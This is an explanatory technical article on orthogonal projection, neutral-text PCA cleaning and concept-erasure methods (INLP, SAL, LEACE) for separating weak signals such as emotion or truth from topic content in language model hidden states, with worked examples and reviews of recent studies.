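# Removing content from language model activations to recover weaker signals: contrastive projection and orthogonal subspaces

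## Hidden states, projections and the weak-signal problem

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Nearly all such models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers for every token, using the lists from the layer below. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. It is a vector h with d coordinates, where d is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 and 3,072 in Llama 3.2 3B. Researchers study hidden states to learn what a model has computed about a text, including properties that the words may not show, such as whether a sentence is true, what emotion it carries or what kind of reasoning the model is using.

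Those properties share the vector with everything else the model has computed. The hidden states of two angry letters, one about a late train and one about a tax bill, may be less similar than those of an angry letter and a calm letter about the same train. The content component of a hidden state is the part that varies with topic, wording or format and obscures the target signal, the property the researcher wants to read. Both labels depend on the research question, since topic is the target for someone who sorts documents by subject. When content accounts for most of the difference between hidden states, a method that compares whole states will mostly detect content, even if the target signal is present.

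### Directions, variance and projection

Most of the methods assume that a property corresponds to a direction, represented by a unit vector u in the d-dimensional space. The coordinate of a state h along u is uᵀ(h − h₀), where h₀ is a baseline, usually the mean state. Svozil explains in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2026) that the sign of this coordinate shows which side of a contrast the state lies on, and its size shows how strongly. If a state is the sum au + bv of two features, projecting it onto u gives a + b(uᵀv). The second term is cross-talk, and it vanishes only when u and v are perpendicular. Svozil also cautions that a model may not use a property that a researcher can read off a direction. This caution applies to everything below.

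Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of states varies most. For N states with mean μ, the covariance matrix is C = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ − μ)(hᵢ − μ)ᵀ, and the variance along a unit vector u is uᵀCu. The first principal component is the u that maximizes this variance, and each later component maximizes it among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The components are eigenvectors of C, and their eigenvalues are the variances along them, which add up to the total variance. PCA uses no labels and ranks directions by variance alone.

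Once a researcher has chosen some directions to delete, orthogonal projection deletes them. Let the columns of a d × k matrix U be k perpendicular unit vectors, an orthonormal basis of the content subspace. Then

Ph = h − UUᵀh.

The product Uᵀh gives the k coordinates of h along the unwanted directions. Multiplying by U rebuilds the part of h along those directions, and the subtraction removes it. The result has coordinate zero along every column of U, has the same coordinate as h along every direction perpendicular to them, and does not change if P is applied again. The columns of U must be perpendicular, because otherwise the formula would subtract the part they share more than once. Differences between topic averages, for example, usually overlap, so the researcher has to orthonormalise them first.

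Deletion removes a few directions and keeps the rest. In Llama 3.2 3B, deleting ten directions leaves 3,062 of the 3,072. Subspace extraction keeps only the coordinates Wᵀh along a few directions W that carry the target, and discards thousands of others. Deletion requires knowing where the unwanted content lies, while extraction requires knowing where the target lies, which is usually harder to determine.

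### A worked example

In a simple model, a hidden state is h = a·u + b·w + noise, where u and w are perpendicular unit vectors. The content a has a standard deviation of 10, the target b is either +1 or −1, and the noise is independent in each coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.2. The difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw, so content adds on average 2 × 10² = 200 to the squared distance between two states. The target adds 2² = 4 when it differs between the states, and noise adds on average 2 × 0.2² = 0.08 per coordinate.

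In three dimensions, the nearest neighbours of a state are therefore the states with a similar a. (With a single content direction, a large sample would contain so many states with nearly the same a that differences in b could determine which were nearest. Real content varies along many directions, and states that nearly match on all of them are rare.) Deleting u leaves two coordinates that together contain 0.16 of noise, compared with 4 for the target, and the two groups separate cleanly.

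Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions. If 1,000 noisy coordinates remain after the deletion, noise alone adds about 80 to the squared distance between two states. This amount varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 3.6, roughly the size of the target's contribution. The last column below gives the chance that a randomly drawn state lies nearer to a random state with the opposite target than to one with the same target. The figures assume normally distributed content and noise.

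| What the comparison uses | Mean squared distance, same target | Mean squared distance, opposite target | Opposite target nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full state, 3 dimensions | 200.2 | 204.2 | 48% |
| u deleted, 2 dimensions left | 0.16 | 4.16 | almost never |
| u deleted, 1,000 dimensions left | 80 | 84 | 19% |
| Only the coordinate along w | 0.08 | 4.08 | almost never |

Deleting u improves the comparison from chance to useful but still poor. Only extraction, in the last row, removes the noise, because the noise is spread over a thousand directions and there is no small subspace to delete. If u and w were not perpendicular, deleting u would also shorten the target. There are separate tests for this failure.

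### Probes and scores

A probe is a classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states to predict a property. Logistic regression, the most common kind, learns a single direction v and computes σ(vᵀh + c), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small neural network that alternates weighted sums with a nonlinear function, so its decision boundaries can be curved.

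Nearest-neighbour accuracy is the share of examples whose label matches the majority label among their k closest examples. The silhouette score of an example is (n − m)/max(m, n), where m is its mean distance to its own group and n is its mean distance to the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means that the groups overlap. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Cross-validation divides the data into parts, tests a probe on each part after training it on the others, and averages the results. When each part consists of whole topics, this is a held-out-topic test, and memorised facts about a topic no longer help the probe.

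These scores can disagree about the same states. In the third row of the table, a threshold on the coordinate along w would classify almost every state correctly, yet the silhouette score is only about 0.02. It rises to about 0.89 when computed on that coordinate alone. A silhouette score near zero in a high-dimensional space is therefore weak evidence that a signal is absent.

### Information and access

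Nothing in the table involves new information. Ph is a function of h, so by the data processing inequality it cannot have more mutual information with a label Y than h has: I(Ph; Y) ≤ I(h; Y). *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) calls this theorem very unintuitive from a practical point of view, because processing noisy data can clearly make it more useful.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, resolve the tension by fixing in advance the set 𝒱 of predictors that a reader may use. The uncertainty about Y that remains given X is then the smallest expected log loss that any predictor in 𝒱 achieves, H_𝒱(Y|X), and the usable information is the reduction that X brings:

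I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y|∅) − H_𝒱(Y|X).

This equals ordinary mutual information when 𝒱 contains every possible predictor, but processing the data can increase it when 𝒱 is restricted. In their example, a message and its encrypted form carry the same mutual information about the sender's plans when the public key is known, because unlimited computation could turn either into the other. A reader of ordinary language can use only the unencrypted message, so decryption makes nearly all of the information usable without adding any.

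How much a projection helps depends on the limits of the method used to read the signal. A nearest-neighbour rule weights every direction by its variance and cannot ignore content, so it can gain a great deal. A linear probe applied to projected states computes vᵀPh, which equals (Pv)ᵀh and is therefore another linear probe on the original states. With unlimited data and no penalty on its weights, a linear probe gains nothing from deletion, but it can gain when samples are small. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information for linear predictors with limited weights. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and grows roughly with the square of the largest input norm. Deleting a large content component reduces the input norms and so tightens the bound, but a worst-case bound is a poor guide to the error in any one experiment.

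Linear projection also cannot make information encoded in a strongly nonlinear form accessible to a linear predictor, whatever the choice of U. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation may contain a lot of information about a label in this form, while a linear predictor can use very little of it.

### How weak the signal is in real models

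The imbalance in the worked example is realistic. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained logistic probes to separate true from false statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured how much of the variance at layer 25 lay along the probe's direction. For arithmetic such as "37 + 15 = 52", the share was between 0.5% and 1%, while the largest perpendicular direction held 28% to 36%. For statements that required counting how many of five cities lie in a given country, the shares were 1.1% and 43%, yet the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.82. A probe can therefore make use of a direction with so little variance that PCA would barely detect it.

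The target signal is not always weak. On simple geographical facts, the truth direction accounted for 14% to 29% of the variance, and on negated statements and conjunctions of two facts, it accounted for more than any perpendicular direction. Removing the top principal component from those states on the assumption that it encodes content could therefore remove the target signal.

Topic is a strong signal and easy to find. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics in Low-Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Saglam, Kassianik et al., 2025) ran scientific abstracts from six fields through 11 models. At the last layer of Llama 3.2 3B, a linear boundary perfectly separated 14 of the 15 pairs of fields; the exception was computer science and electrical engineering. Within a field, fewer than a tenth of the principal components often explained 90% of the variance. Wording is also a strong signal. *Bongard*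 (2026) searched a model's centred states for each item's partner. It found the partner for 93% of paraphrase pairs, which share most of their words, but for at most 11% of other related pairs that the model had encoded separately.

The directions of largest variance often represent neither the content nor the target signal. Transformers tend to produce massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, especially the first, largely regardless of the input. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that, because of these values, the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. Leaving out the first token cut the share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7%. Massive activations also distort plain averages. *Architecture-Dependent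 Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that averaging over all tokens gave a cosine similarity near 1.000 for essentially any two words, including random pairs, until the first position was excluded.

Large variance along a direction also doesn't mean that the model relies on it. Two directions hold 90% of the variance in the final layer of GPT-2, and *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) shows that removing the variation along them, while keeping the mean, barely harms the model's predictions. Quemy also pushed final-layer states a fixed small distance in various directions. Pushes along the eight directions of highest variance moved the output distribution by an average of 0.12 nats (a nat is a unit of information), compared with 0.56 for eight random directions and 6.0 for the eight to which the predictions were most sensitive.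 This pattern varies by model family. The variance in Pythia-70m never concentrates in a few directions, and in the Qwen models it does so in the middle layers instead. Deleting a large principal component that holds only a massive activation may leave the topic untouched, so the first step is to establish what the component contains.

### Two procedures with one name

The phrase "contrastive projection" has at least two meanings in this literature, both different from the projection P defined above. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) subtracts the hidden states of two closely matched prompts, such as "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was", and multiplies the difference by the matrix the model uses to turn states into vocabulary token scores. This form of paired differencing cancels content the prompts share and fits no parameters. In the LessWrong post *transformers have computational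 signatures orthogonal to …* (2026), the phrase refers to a small MLP trained on labelled examples to bring those with the same label together and move the others apart. The post credits the MLP with stripping away "topic-dominant dimensions", but an MLP can also transform the space nonlinearly as well as discard parts of it. Because training uses the target labels, any grouping the MLP produces needs to be checked on examples it has not seen.

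## Removing the main directions of unlabelled or neutral text

The simplest methods for removing content do not require it to be labelled. They treat whatever is common or prominent in the activations from a body of text as background and subtract it. The weakest version subtracts only the average activation. Stronger versions remove the directions along which activations vary most, and the most careful of these estimate those directions from text that lacks the target signal.

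### Subtracting the mean

The hidden states of a language model do not centre on zero. They share a large offset, which makes even unrelated states look similar. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write a state from a text that shows some behaviour as

xᵢ = αᵢf + b + vᵢ,

where f is the direction of the behaviour, b is the shared offset and vᵢ is everything particular to that text. If the vᵢ are independent with mean zero, they cancel in a large average and leave αf + b. The average state over general text approximates b, so subtracting it leaves αf. They use the result for steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states while the model generates text, in order to change what it writes.

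The offset can hide the behaviour. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged the states of GPT-2 XL over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories and looked up the vocabulary tokens that best matched each average. Without centring, all three genres had the same top five tokens, "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". With centring, the fantasy vector matched "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports vector matched "victorious" and "triumph". In GPT-J-6B, they averaged states over worked examples of six simple tasks and used each average to trigger its task. Centring raised accuracy at layer 15 from 29.2% to 45.7%, and most of the gain came from two tasks, naming capitals and translating into French. Centring did not help at every layer, and the size of the offset did not predict which layers would benefit.

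Centring subtracts the same vector from every state, which changes cosine similarities but not the distances between states, so it doesn't change the results of the nearest-neighbour rule in the worked example above. The derivation also assumes that the content of the target texts averages out. If every angry text in the sample is about trains, the vᵢ share a component for trains, which stays in the estimate of f.

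### From the top components to neutral text

In 2018, Mu and Viswanath introduced all-but-the-top, a method for cleaning word vectors (one fixed vector per word). It subtracts the mean and then removes the few directions along which the centred vectors vary most. In the notation used here, it replaces h with P(h − μ), where the columns of U are the top principal components of the vectors themselves. The cleaned vectors did better on downstream tasks, and Jorgensen and colleagues credit this work with inspiring mean-centring.

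All-but-the-top removes the leading principal components regardless of what they encode, and in hidden states these can include the target signal. A safer procedure is to estimate the components on text in which that signal does not vary. For example, if none of the texts expresses an emotion, differences in emotion cannot produce the leading components.

### Anthropic's emotion vectors

The best-known use of neutral text is in Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's study of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 205,200 one-paragraph stories about a character who feels a given emotion, 12 for each combination of 171 emotion words and 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through actions,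 dialogue and bodily sensations.

They then ran the stories through the model and averaged each story's hidden states from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They averaged the results over the 1,200 stories for each emotion e to get a vector μₑ, then subtracted the mean μ̄ over all emotions to get the raw emotion vector μₑ − μ̄.

For the last step, they had the model write neutral dialogues in which a person asks an AI assistant for help with code, facts or office work and neither expresses any feeling, not even politeness. They computed the principal components of the states on these dialogues, kept the top K that together explain 50% of the variance, and deleted them from each emotion vector:

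vₑ = (I − U_K U_Kᵀ)(μₑ − μ̄).

The first principal component of the resulting vectors accounts for 26% of the variance and correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The second accounts for 15% and correlates at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, or intensity.

### What the last step adds

Every emotion has the same number of stories on each topic, and this balance already helps remove much of the unwanted content. Suppose the state for a story is the sum of a general mean m, a topic effect c_t, an emotion effect sₑ, an interaction r_{e,t} specific to the pair, and noise. The average of c_t is the same for every emotion, so subtracting μ̄ removes it exactly. Averaging over 1,200 stories reduces the noise by a factor of about 35, the square root of 1,200. The remaining contamination is whatever accompanies an emotion across all topics. For example, angry stories may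 contain more short sentences or mention broken dishes more often. Neutral dialogues about code and geography are unlikely to vary in how often they mention broken dishes, so their principal components are poorly suited to removing that difference.

Projection also removes cross-talk from content, which balancing the topics cannot do. Balanced topics give a good estimate of the emotion direction, but that direction may not be perpendicular to the content directions, and the texts that researchers later read with it are not balanced. In the worked example above, suppose the content direction u and the target direction w have a dot product of 0.3 instead of 0. Reading a state along w then gives the target, ±1, plus cross-talk from content with a standard deviation of 3. The sign of the reading is right only about 63% of the time, even though w is exactly correct. Removing u from w shrinks the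 target's contribution from 1 to 0.91 but eliminates the cross-talk, so the sign is almost always right.

This fits the only comparison that Sofroniew and colleagues describe. They report in a footnote, without giving figures, that the projection smoothed some of the token-to-token fluctuation in the readings and that the qualitative findings also hold with the raw vectors.

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B with 205,200 new stories and 500 neutral dialogues on the same 100 topics. The projection removed 18% of the variance of the raw emotion vectors. If each dialogue contributed one averaged state, at most 250 components would explain half the variance in the neutral dialogues, and projecting out a random subspace of that size would remove about 5% of the variance in Gemma's 4,608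 dimensions. The emotion vectors therefore overlap with neutral variation much more than they would by chance. The overlap could be confounds or emotion signal that shares directions with ordinary content, and the percentage alone is not enough to tell which.

Hollowell used the cleaned vectors for his main analyses, and they matched human ratings of pleasantness at 0.72. They matched arousal ratings at 0.67, but only in late layers and with the full set of emotions, so he does not count that result as replicated. After cleaning, at least 52% of the vectors still reached their maximum on tokens with no conceptual content, which is an obvious confound.

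Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, report results for raw and cleaned vectors separately. They used two small Qwen2.5 models and took both the texts for eight emotions and 12,810 neutral texts from GoEmotions, a labelled dataset that is not balanced by topic, so the projection had more to remove than in Anthropic's design. Cleaning made the vectors better at telling emotions apart and brought their positive–negative axis closer to a separately estimated sentiment direction. Steering along the cleaned axis changed the model's sentiment judgements more than the strongest of 50 random directions did, whereas steering along the raw axis changed them less. However, cleaning did not consistently improve probes that predicted sentiment from the eight emotion scores. The gain in telling emotions apart should also be discounted somewhat, because Khan and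 colleagues chose the layer for each model by how well the cleaned vectors did at that same task.

Other studies use this step but don't measure its effect separately. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) reports that, after cleaning with 250 neutral stories, the correct emotion had an average rank of 3.9 out of 23, compared with 12 by chance, but raw vectors might have done as well. *Gemotions*, a replication on Gemma 4 31B with 1,200 neutral dialogues, describes the step as removing syntax, topic and style, but reports results only for cleaned vectors.

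### The reproduction on Llama 3.1 8B

In *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to repeat the first part of Anthropic's study, with the full number of stories and 200 neutral dialogues, and set a pass mark for each of eleven criteria. Several criteria concern the model's preferences among 64 activities. Hong had the model choose between pairs of activities and converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess.

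| Criterion | Pass mark | Result | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emotion's own word is among the 20 tokens its vector promotes most | 20 of 171 | 57 | Yes |
| 2. Opposite emotions push token scores in opposite directions | 4 of 5 pairs | 5 | Yes |
| 3. Intended emotion scores highest on a scenario that only implies it | 8 of 12 | 9 | Yes |
| 4. Mean rank of the intended emotion among 12 | 3.0 or lower | 1.33 | Yes |
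| 5. Score moves the expected way as a number in the prompt changes, such as a drug dose | 17 of 24 | 19 | Yes |
| 6. Rank correlation with that number exceeds 0.7 in size | 12 of 24 | 20 | Yes |
| 7. Elo gap between the most and least preferred categories of activity | 200 | 689 | Yes |
| 8. Top three correlates of preference are positive emotions, bottom three negative | 2 of each | 3 of each | Yes |
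| 9. Emotions whose score correlates with preference above 0.3 in size | 5 of 171 | 139 | Yes |
| 10. Correlation between criterion 9's values and the effects of steering | 0.4 in size | −0.962 | Yes |
| 11. Steering with an emotion moves preferences the expected way | 25 of 35 | 3 | No |

The table lists ten passes and one failure, but Hong's abstract reports nine passes out of eleven. Nine would be correct if criterion 10 had failed, and there is a good case that it did, because Hong set its pass mark on the size of the correlation and ignored the sign. Sofroniew and colleagues had found a correlation of +0.85 in Claude, where emotions that went with preferred activities increased the model's preference for activities when added to its states. In Llama, adding them lowered the model's preference for the steered activities on average.

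Hong attributes the reversal to Llama's safety training, arguing that positive emotions make the model more firmly reject the 12 of 32 steered activities that were aversive, misaligned or unsafe, which pulls the average down. An earlier run with fewer categories supports this, since steering with "grateful" raised the average by 0.5 points in that run but lowered it by 4.5 in the full one. But Anthropic found no reversal with activities from the same eight categories. The effects in Llama are also tiny. Steering with "content" lowered its average rating by 4.6 points and "hostile" raised it by 0.7, whereas "blissful" raised Claude's by 212 and "hostile" lowered it by 303.

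The first nine criteria are reasonable evidence that emotion vectors can be found in a small open model. They provide little evidence about the effect of the neutral projection, because Hong applied it throughout and has no results for raw vectors.

### Cleaning the vector or cleaning the states

Anthropic's procedure deletes content from the emotion vector, while the projection described earlier deletes it from the hidden states. For a dot product the choice makes no difference. P is symmetric, so

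(Pv)·h = vᵀPᵀh = vᵀPh = v·(Ph).

Cleaning both also gives the same number, because applying P twice is the same as applying it once.

Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors, and there the choice matters:

cos(Pv, h) = vᵀPh / (‖Pv‖ ‖h‖), while cos(v, Ph) = vᵀPh / (‖v‖ ‖Ph‖).

The first version cleans only the vector, so its cosine still divides by the norm of the whole state, including the content that P was supposed to remove. For example, suppose two noiseless states both have a target value of 1 but have content values of 10 and 2, and the content and target directions are perpendicular. Cleaning only the vector gives cosines of 0.10 and 0.45, so the state with more content appears to express the target less. Cleaning the states gives a cosine of 1 for both.

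Sofroniew and colleagues cleaned the vectors, and several of their figures plot cosine similarities with the model's activations. The distortion may be mild. In a 2026 LessWrong post on the geometry of hidden states, Guda found that the lengths of states varied very little in the models tested. If ‖h‖ is nearly constant, dividing by it rescales every score by about the same amount and preserves their order. Hong reports cosine similarities from about −1.5 to 2.0, but cosines must lie between −1 and 1. Hong attributes the wide range to larger states in Llama, but a true cosine doesn't depend on a state's length, so these must be some kind of unnormalised score.

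Methods that compare states with one another, such as a nearest-neighbour rule or a silhouette score, use no emotion vector, so the states themselves must be cleaned. Cleaning stored copies does not affect the model, but changing the same directions while the model runs can alter its output, as the model may rely on directions that a researcher treats as background. Guda rotated states within the few directions of highest variance at every step of text generation, which scrambled the content in those directions but preserved its overall size. This changed the first generated token for 64% of prompts, whereas rotating within 12 random directions left the text unchanged for about 23 tokens on average.

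### How many components to delete

The 50% rule fixes a share of variance, so the number of components depends on the neutral texts. Guda's measurements show how much this number can vary between sets of texts. After removing the direction of the token that the model was about to predict, he calculated the effective number of dimensions, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal components. The formula gives k when k of the variances are equal and the rest are zero. The states had about 4 effective dimensions for 224 tightly controlled short questions and 13.6 for 96 varied story openings. Paraphrases, added clutter and changes of format barely affected the number, while adding distinct items raised it substantially. Wider models did not have more effective dimensions. A narrow neutral set will therefore miss content directions that matter in more varied text.

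The rule can also stop too early when the states contain a massive activation, because a single component can then reach 50%. Starting the average at the 50th token avoids this in some models but not all.

Components estimated from a small set of neutral texts are unreliable. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) applied the 50% rule to 40 neutral stories, which can define at most 39 directions, some of which reflect only quirks of individual stories. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) used a fixed number of components, ten, estimated from 96 neutral passages.

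In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) chose K, the rank of the subspace they deleted, by testing what that subspace contained. They wanted to reduce second-guessing in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. An existing method, SEAL, averages the states at the start of paragraphs with words such as "wait" or "verify" and subtracts the average for ordinary working paragraphs. The difference can retain content from the problem, because second-guessing tends to occur at the harder points. To estimate that content, they ran only the text of 100 mathematics questions through the model, without any reasoning. They averaged the states for each question and took the top K principal components as the content subspace.

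They then trained probes to identify which of seven branches of mathematics a question came from. One probe used only the part of the state inside the content subspace, and another used only the remainder. A probe on the full state reached 65% accuracy, compared with about 14% for guessing.

| Components deleted | Accuracy inside the content subspace | Accuracy on the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 62% |
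| 2 | 32% | 60% |
| 4 | 39% | 25% |
| 8 | 50% | 11% |
| 16 | 53% | 5% |

Deleting two components left nearly all of the subject information in the remainder, so the directions of largest variance were again not the most important for topic. Deleting four components instead of two cut accuracy on the remainder by more than half, and Zhuang and colleagues chose four.

The 5% accuracy in the last two rows is well below the roughly 14% expected from a state with no subject information, so it isn't evidence of better erasure. The accuracy is probably this low because the components came from the same 100 questions that the probes were tested on. Deleting enough components brings the average remainder for each subject close to zero. If the remainders of a subject's n questions add up to zero and one question is held out for testing, the average remainder of the other n − 1 questions points in the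 opposite direction from the held-out one. A probe trained on those questions will tend to assign the held-out question to a different subject. Estimating the subspace on separate questions would avoid this. The same arithmetic could explain a result that puzzled Guda, who found that after the leading directions were removed, prompts from the same group became less similar to each other than to prompts from other groups.

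Deleting the four components barely changed how well steering worked. On 500 test problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model solved 18.2% without steering, 42.6% with the SEAL vector, and 44.2% with the projected SEAL vector. Zhuang and colleagues also tried building the vector only from paragraph openings where repeated runs of the model from the same point reliably produced second-guessing. This filter alone raised accuracy to 49.6%, and adding projection raised it to 50.4%, a gain of 0.8 points, or four problems. Accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 2.3 points across vectors built from random selections of paragraph openings. At half the steering strength, projecting the SEAL vector lowered accuracy from 34.8% to 34.2%.

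Zhuang and colleagues claim only that their probes show the subspace contains information about the subject of a question. The only evidence that the unwanted content in the steering vector lies in that subspace is the small gain in accuracy.

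## Removing content that has been labelled

When each text is labelled with its topic, language or format, a researcher can estimate the content directions from the differences between labelled groups. This does not require assuming that content is whatever varies most, which was false for Zhuang and colleagues' mathematics questions. Most of the methods below come from research on concept erasure, which aims to stop a classifier from using an attribute such as gender. Here z is the content label and y is the target label. With k topics, z is a list of k numbers, with a one for the text's topic and zeros elsewhere.

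### Subtracting the average for each label

Residualisation fits a linear regression that predicts each coordinate of a hidden state from the state's label, then subtracts the prediction. With topic labels, the prediction is the topic's mean state, so the output is h − μ_z. Every topic then has the same mean in the data used to fit the regression. The method also works with numerical labels, such as the length of a text.

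He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this kind of regression needs the label of every state it cleans, including new ones. In a held-out-topic test, the fitting data contain no mean for the new topic, so the researcher has to estimate one from the test texts.

Residualisation also removes only the differences between topic averages. In the first worked example, the content value a had a variance of 100. If 64 of that came from differences between topics and 36 from differences among texts on the same topic, residualisation would leave the 36, which would add 72 to the average squared distance between two states, compared with 4 for the target. Projecting out the content direction u removes both parts and needs no label for new states, which is why the other methods use projection.

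### Iterative nullspace projection

In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict the content label, then uses orthogonal projection to remove the states' components along the classifier's weight vectors. It repeats both steps on the projected states until a new classifier does no better than guessing or it reaches a set number of rounds. The output is a single matrix P that can be applied to unlabelled states. If INLP stops because it has reached the set number of rounds, information about the label may remain in the states.

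INLP can delete far more than necessary. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a later method of the same name and compared it with INLP on part-of-speech labels, such as noun and verb, in BERT, a language model with 768-dimensional activations. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP with 18 labels removed 360 and still left a classifier able to predict the labels better than by always guessing the most common one.

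The direction that best separates two groups usually differs from the direction between their means. Suppose states have two coordinates and the texts divide equally between two topics, with means (3, 1) and (−3, −1). The noise is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 3 in the first coordinate and 0.5 in the second. The means differ more in the first coordinate, but the second separates the topics more cleanly, so the best classifier relies mostly on the second, with a weight vector proportional to (1, 12).

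Deleting that vector leaves 92% of the difference between the means, now mixed with a lot of noise, and a new classifier still identifies the topic 83% of the time. A second round deletes the only remaining dimension. Deleting the direction (3, 1) instead would have made the topics indistinguishable in one step.

| Method | Dimensions left | Mean squared change to a state | Best linear accuracy afterwards |
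|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 99% |
| Residualisation | 2 | 10 | 50% |
| INLP, one round | 1 | 1.9 | 83% |
| INLP, two rounds | 0 | 19.3 | 50% |
| Mean projection or SAL | 1 | 18.1 | 50% |
| LEACE | 1 | 12 | 50% |

In 2022, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed an alternative, RLACE. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as a game in which a linear predictor is trained to recover the label and a linear map of limited rank is trained to prevent this. RLACE therefore chooses directions by how well a classifier can still predict the label after they are deleted, whereas INLP deletes the directions that the current classifier uses.

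### Why equal means defeat every linear classifier

If every topic has the same mean state μ, no linear predictor can do better than the best constant guess. A linear predictor computes scores b + Vh from a state h. The log loss used in logistic regression is convex in these scores, so the loss at an average score is never more than the average of the losses. Replacing every state in a topic with the topic's mean therefore cannot increase the predictor's average loss. Because the topics share the mean μ, this replacement gives every text the same score, b + Vμ, which is a constant guess.

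Conversely, if no linear classifier has a lower log loss than the best constant guess, the class means must be equal. For two topics coded as z = 0 and z = 1, start from the best constant guess and add a weight vector v. The gradient of the log loss with respect to v at v = 0 is −Cov(h, z), which is zero only when the two means are equal. If they differ, a small step along Cov(h, z) lowers the loss. *LEACE* proves the equivalence for any number of classes and calls the resulting property linear guardedness, here called linear erasure.

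"Better" in this theorem means a lower convex loss, so a threshold chosen in another way can still succeed. Suppose a coordinate equals +1 for 90% of texts about trains and −9 for the other 10%, and −1 for 90% of texts about taxes and +9 for the other 10%. Both means are zero, so a fully fitted logistic regression gives the coordinate zero weight. A threshold at zero still identifies the topic 90% of the time. Nonlinear classifiers may recover more information.

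The theorem also makes a common check less informative. He and colleagues note that if a researcher makes the means equal and then fits a logistic probe to the same data, the probe's AUROC is 0.5 by construction. This result doesn't show whether a probe would also fail on new texts, where the estimated means will be slightly wrong.

### Mean projection and spectral attribute removal

Mean projection, which Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed in 2022, applies this principle directly to two groups. It takes the difference between their means, δ = μ₁ − μ₀, and deletes it:

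Ph = h − δ(δᵀh)/(δᵀδ).

Both groups then have the same mean, so linear erasure holds on the fitting data after a single deletion.

Spectral attribute removal (SAL), from Shao, Ziser and Cohen, extends mean projection to more than two groups, and is the same as mean projection when there are two. It starts with the cross-covariance matrix G = Cov(h, z), which has one column per topic. Column j equals p_j(μ_j − μ), where p_j is the share of texts on topic j, so each column points from the overall mean to a topic mean. The singular value decomposition of G gives perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly they covary with the labels. SAL deletes the top n by orthogonal projection.

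The columns of G add up to zero, so k topics define at most k − 1 directions. This is why 18 parts of speech required 17 deletions. Deleting all the directions along which G is nonzero guarantees linear erasure, but deleting fewer leaves some of the differences between means. The directions cover only the topics in the sample, so the mean of a new topic may lie partly outside their span, and the projection will leave that part in place.

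### Least-squares concept erasure

*LEACE* shows that a map h → Ph + b achieves linear erasure if and only if PG = 0. This condition determines which directions P must delete, but leaves open which subspace it maps the states onto. SAL uses an orthogonal projection, which maps each state onto the subspace perpendicular to the deleted directions. An oblique projection deletes the same directions but maps states onto a subspace that is not perpendicular to them. Applying either projection a second time changes nothing.

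Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) uses this freedom to change the states as little as possible on average. Its inputs are the mean μ, the covariance matrix C of the states, and G. Its formula is

r(h) = h − C^{1/2} Q C^{−1/2}(h − μ),

where Q is the orthogonal projection onto the span of the columns of C^{−1/2}G. If C has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place. Reading the formula from right to left, LEACE centres the state, rescales it so that every direction has variance 1 (whitening), finds the part that covaries with the labels, and undoes the rescaling. It then subtracts the result from the original state. No other affine map that achieves linear erasure has a smaller mean squared change, and this is true however one weights the directions in measuring the change.

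With two groups, the formula simplifies to

r(h) = h − s(h)δ, where s(h) = δᵀC⁻¹(h − μ)/(δᵀC⁻¹δ).

LEACE first estimates how much content the state contains, using the direction C⁻¹δ, and then moves the state along δ by that amount. In the table's example, C⁻¹δ is the classifier's direction, (1, 12). INLP failed because it used that direction for deletion as well as estimation. Mean projection correctly deletes along δ, but it also uses δ to estimate the amount. That estimate includes the large noise in the first coordinate, so mean projection changes the states more than LEACE does. Residualisation changes them least because it uses the true label instead of an estimate.

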